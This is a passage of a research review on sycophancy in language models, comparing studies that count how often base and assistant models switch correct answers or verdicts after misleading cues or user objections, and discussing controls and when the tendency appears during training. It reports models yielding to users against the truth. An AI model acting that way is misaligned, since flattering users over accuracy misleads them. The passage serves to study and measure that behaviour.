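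Gupta, Zhang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), although four of their five model families were the same. They counted how often a model answered a question correctly on its own but switched to a wrong letter after a misleading cue, such as a user's suggestion, an irrelevant argument or few-shot examples with wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B switched 11 times as a base model and about 5,950 times as an assistant. Gemma, Mistral and OLMo 2 showed the same pattern, but Qwen2.5 switched more often as a base model (5,580 times) than as an assistant (about 3,680).

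These are counts, not rates, so a base model that answers fewer questions correctly has fewer chances to switch. For OLMo 2, the paper also gives a rate, which rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after training on example conversations, so the number of correct answers does not fully explain the increase. Letter preference is another possible cause. A model that always answers A gets some questions right by luck and never switches, so it would count as perfectly resistant to sycophancy under this method. Gupta and colleagues do not test for this, but measuring the shift in log-odds, as Yao and colleagues did, would distinguish a model that ignores the cue from one whose letter preference outweighs it.

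Qwen2.5's developers used earlier assistants to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for its behaviour, but their comparison can't test it. If they are right, a "base model" can pick up an assistant's habits before anyone trains it as an assistant.

### When sycophancy appears during training

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 models through 741 stages of training. In their test, a user describes an action, such as baking peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, and asks whether it was wrong or acceptable. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict, the user objects, and the model gives a second verdict. They run every case with both first verdicts and both orders of the answer words, so a preference for "wrong" or for whichever word comes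 first does not by itself count as yielding to the user.

They subtract the changes that occur when the user replies with a neutral remark instead of an objection. At the end of its main pretraining, OLMo 3 7B abandoned the first verdict with an average probability of 46% after the neutral remark alone. Without such a control, a high rate of abandoned answers, like the 59 to 78% that Yang and colleagues found in base models, may partly measure how unstable the answers are.

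With the control, a user's contrary opinion made most of the models more likely to change their verdicts before any training as assistants, though the effect appeared at different points. It was present in K2-Horizon 3.7B from the first available checkpoint, but was small in Apertus 8B until that model was trained on example conversations. In OLMo 3 7B, a contrary opinion raised the probability of a changed verdict by 24 percentage points at the end of the main pretraining and by 59 points after 2,000 steps of midtraining, which introduced data containing instructions.

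Yao and colleagues found that base models mostly keep their answers when a user asks "Are you sure?". The models in that study had chosen their answers themselves, but Huang and Cai tested whether models keep a verdict that someone else wrote for them, which could be easier to abandon.

The jump in OLMo 3 is also relevant to the practice questions that Tice and colleagues added. When the user stated an opinion in the first message, before the model had given a verdict, the model's tendency to follow that opinion hardly changed over the same 2,000 steps. The new data may have taught the model how a conversation with an objecting user usually continues without making it more deferential in general. Huang and Cai caution that several features of the training changed together, so they can't isolate the cause. But base models from before and after midtraining can differ in how they handle a test's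 format as well as in what they favour, so a comparison between them needs to check both.
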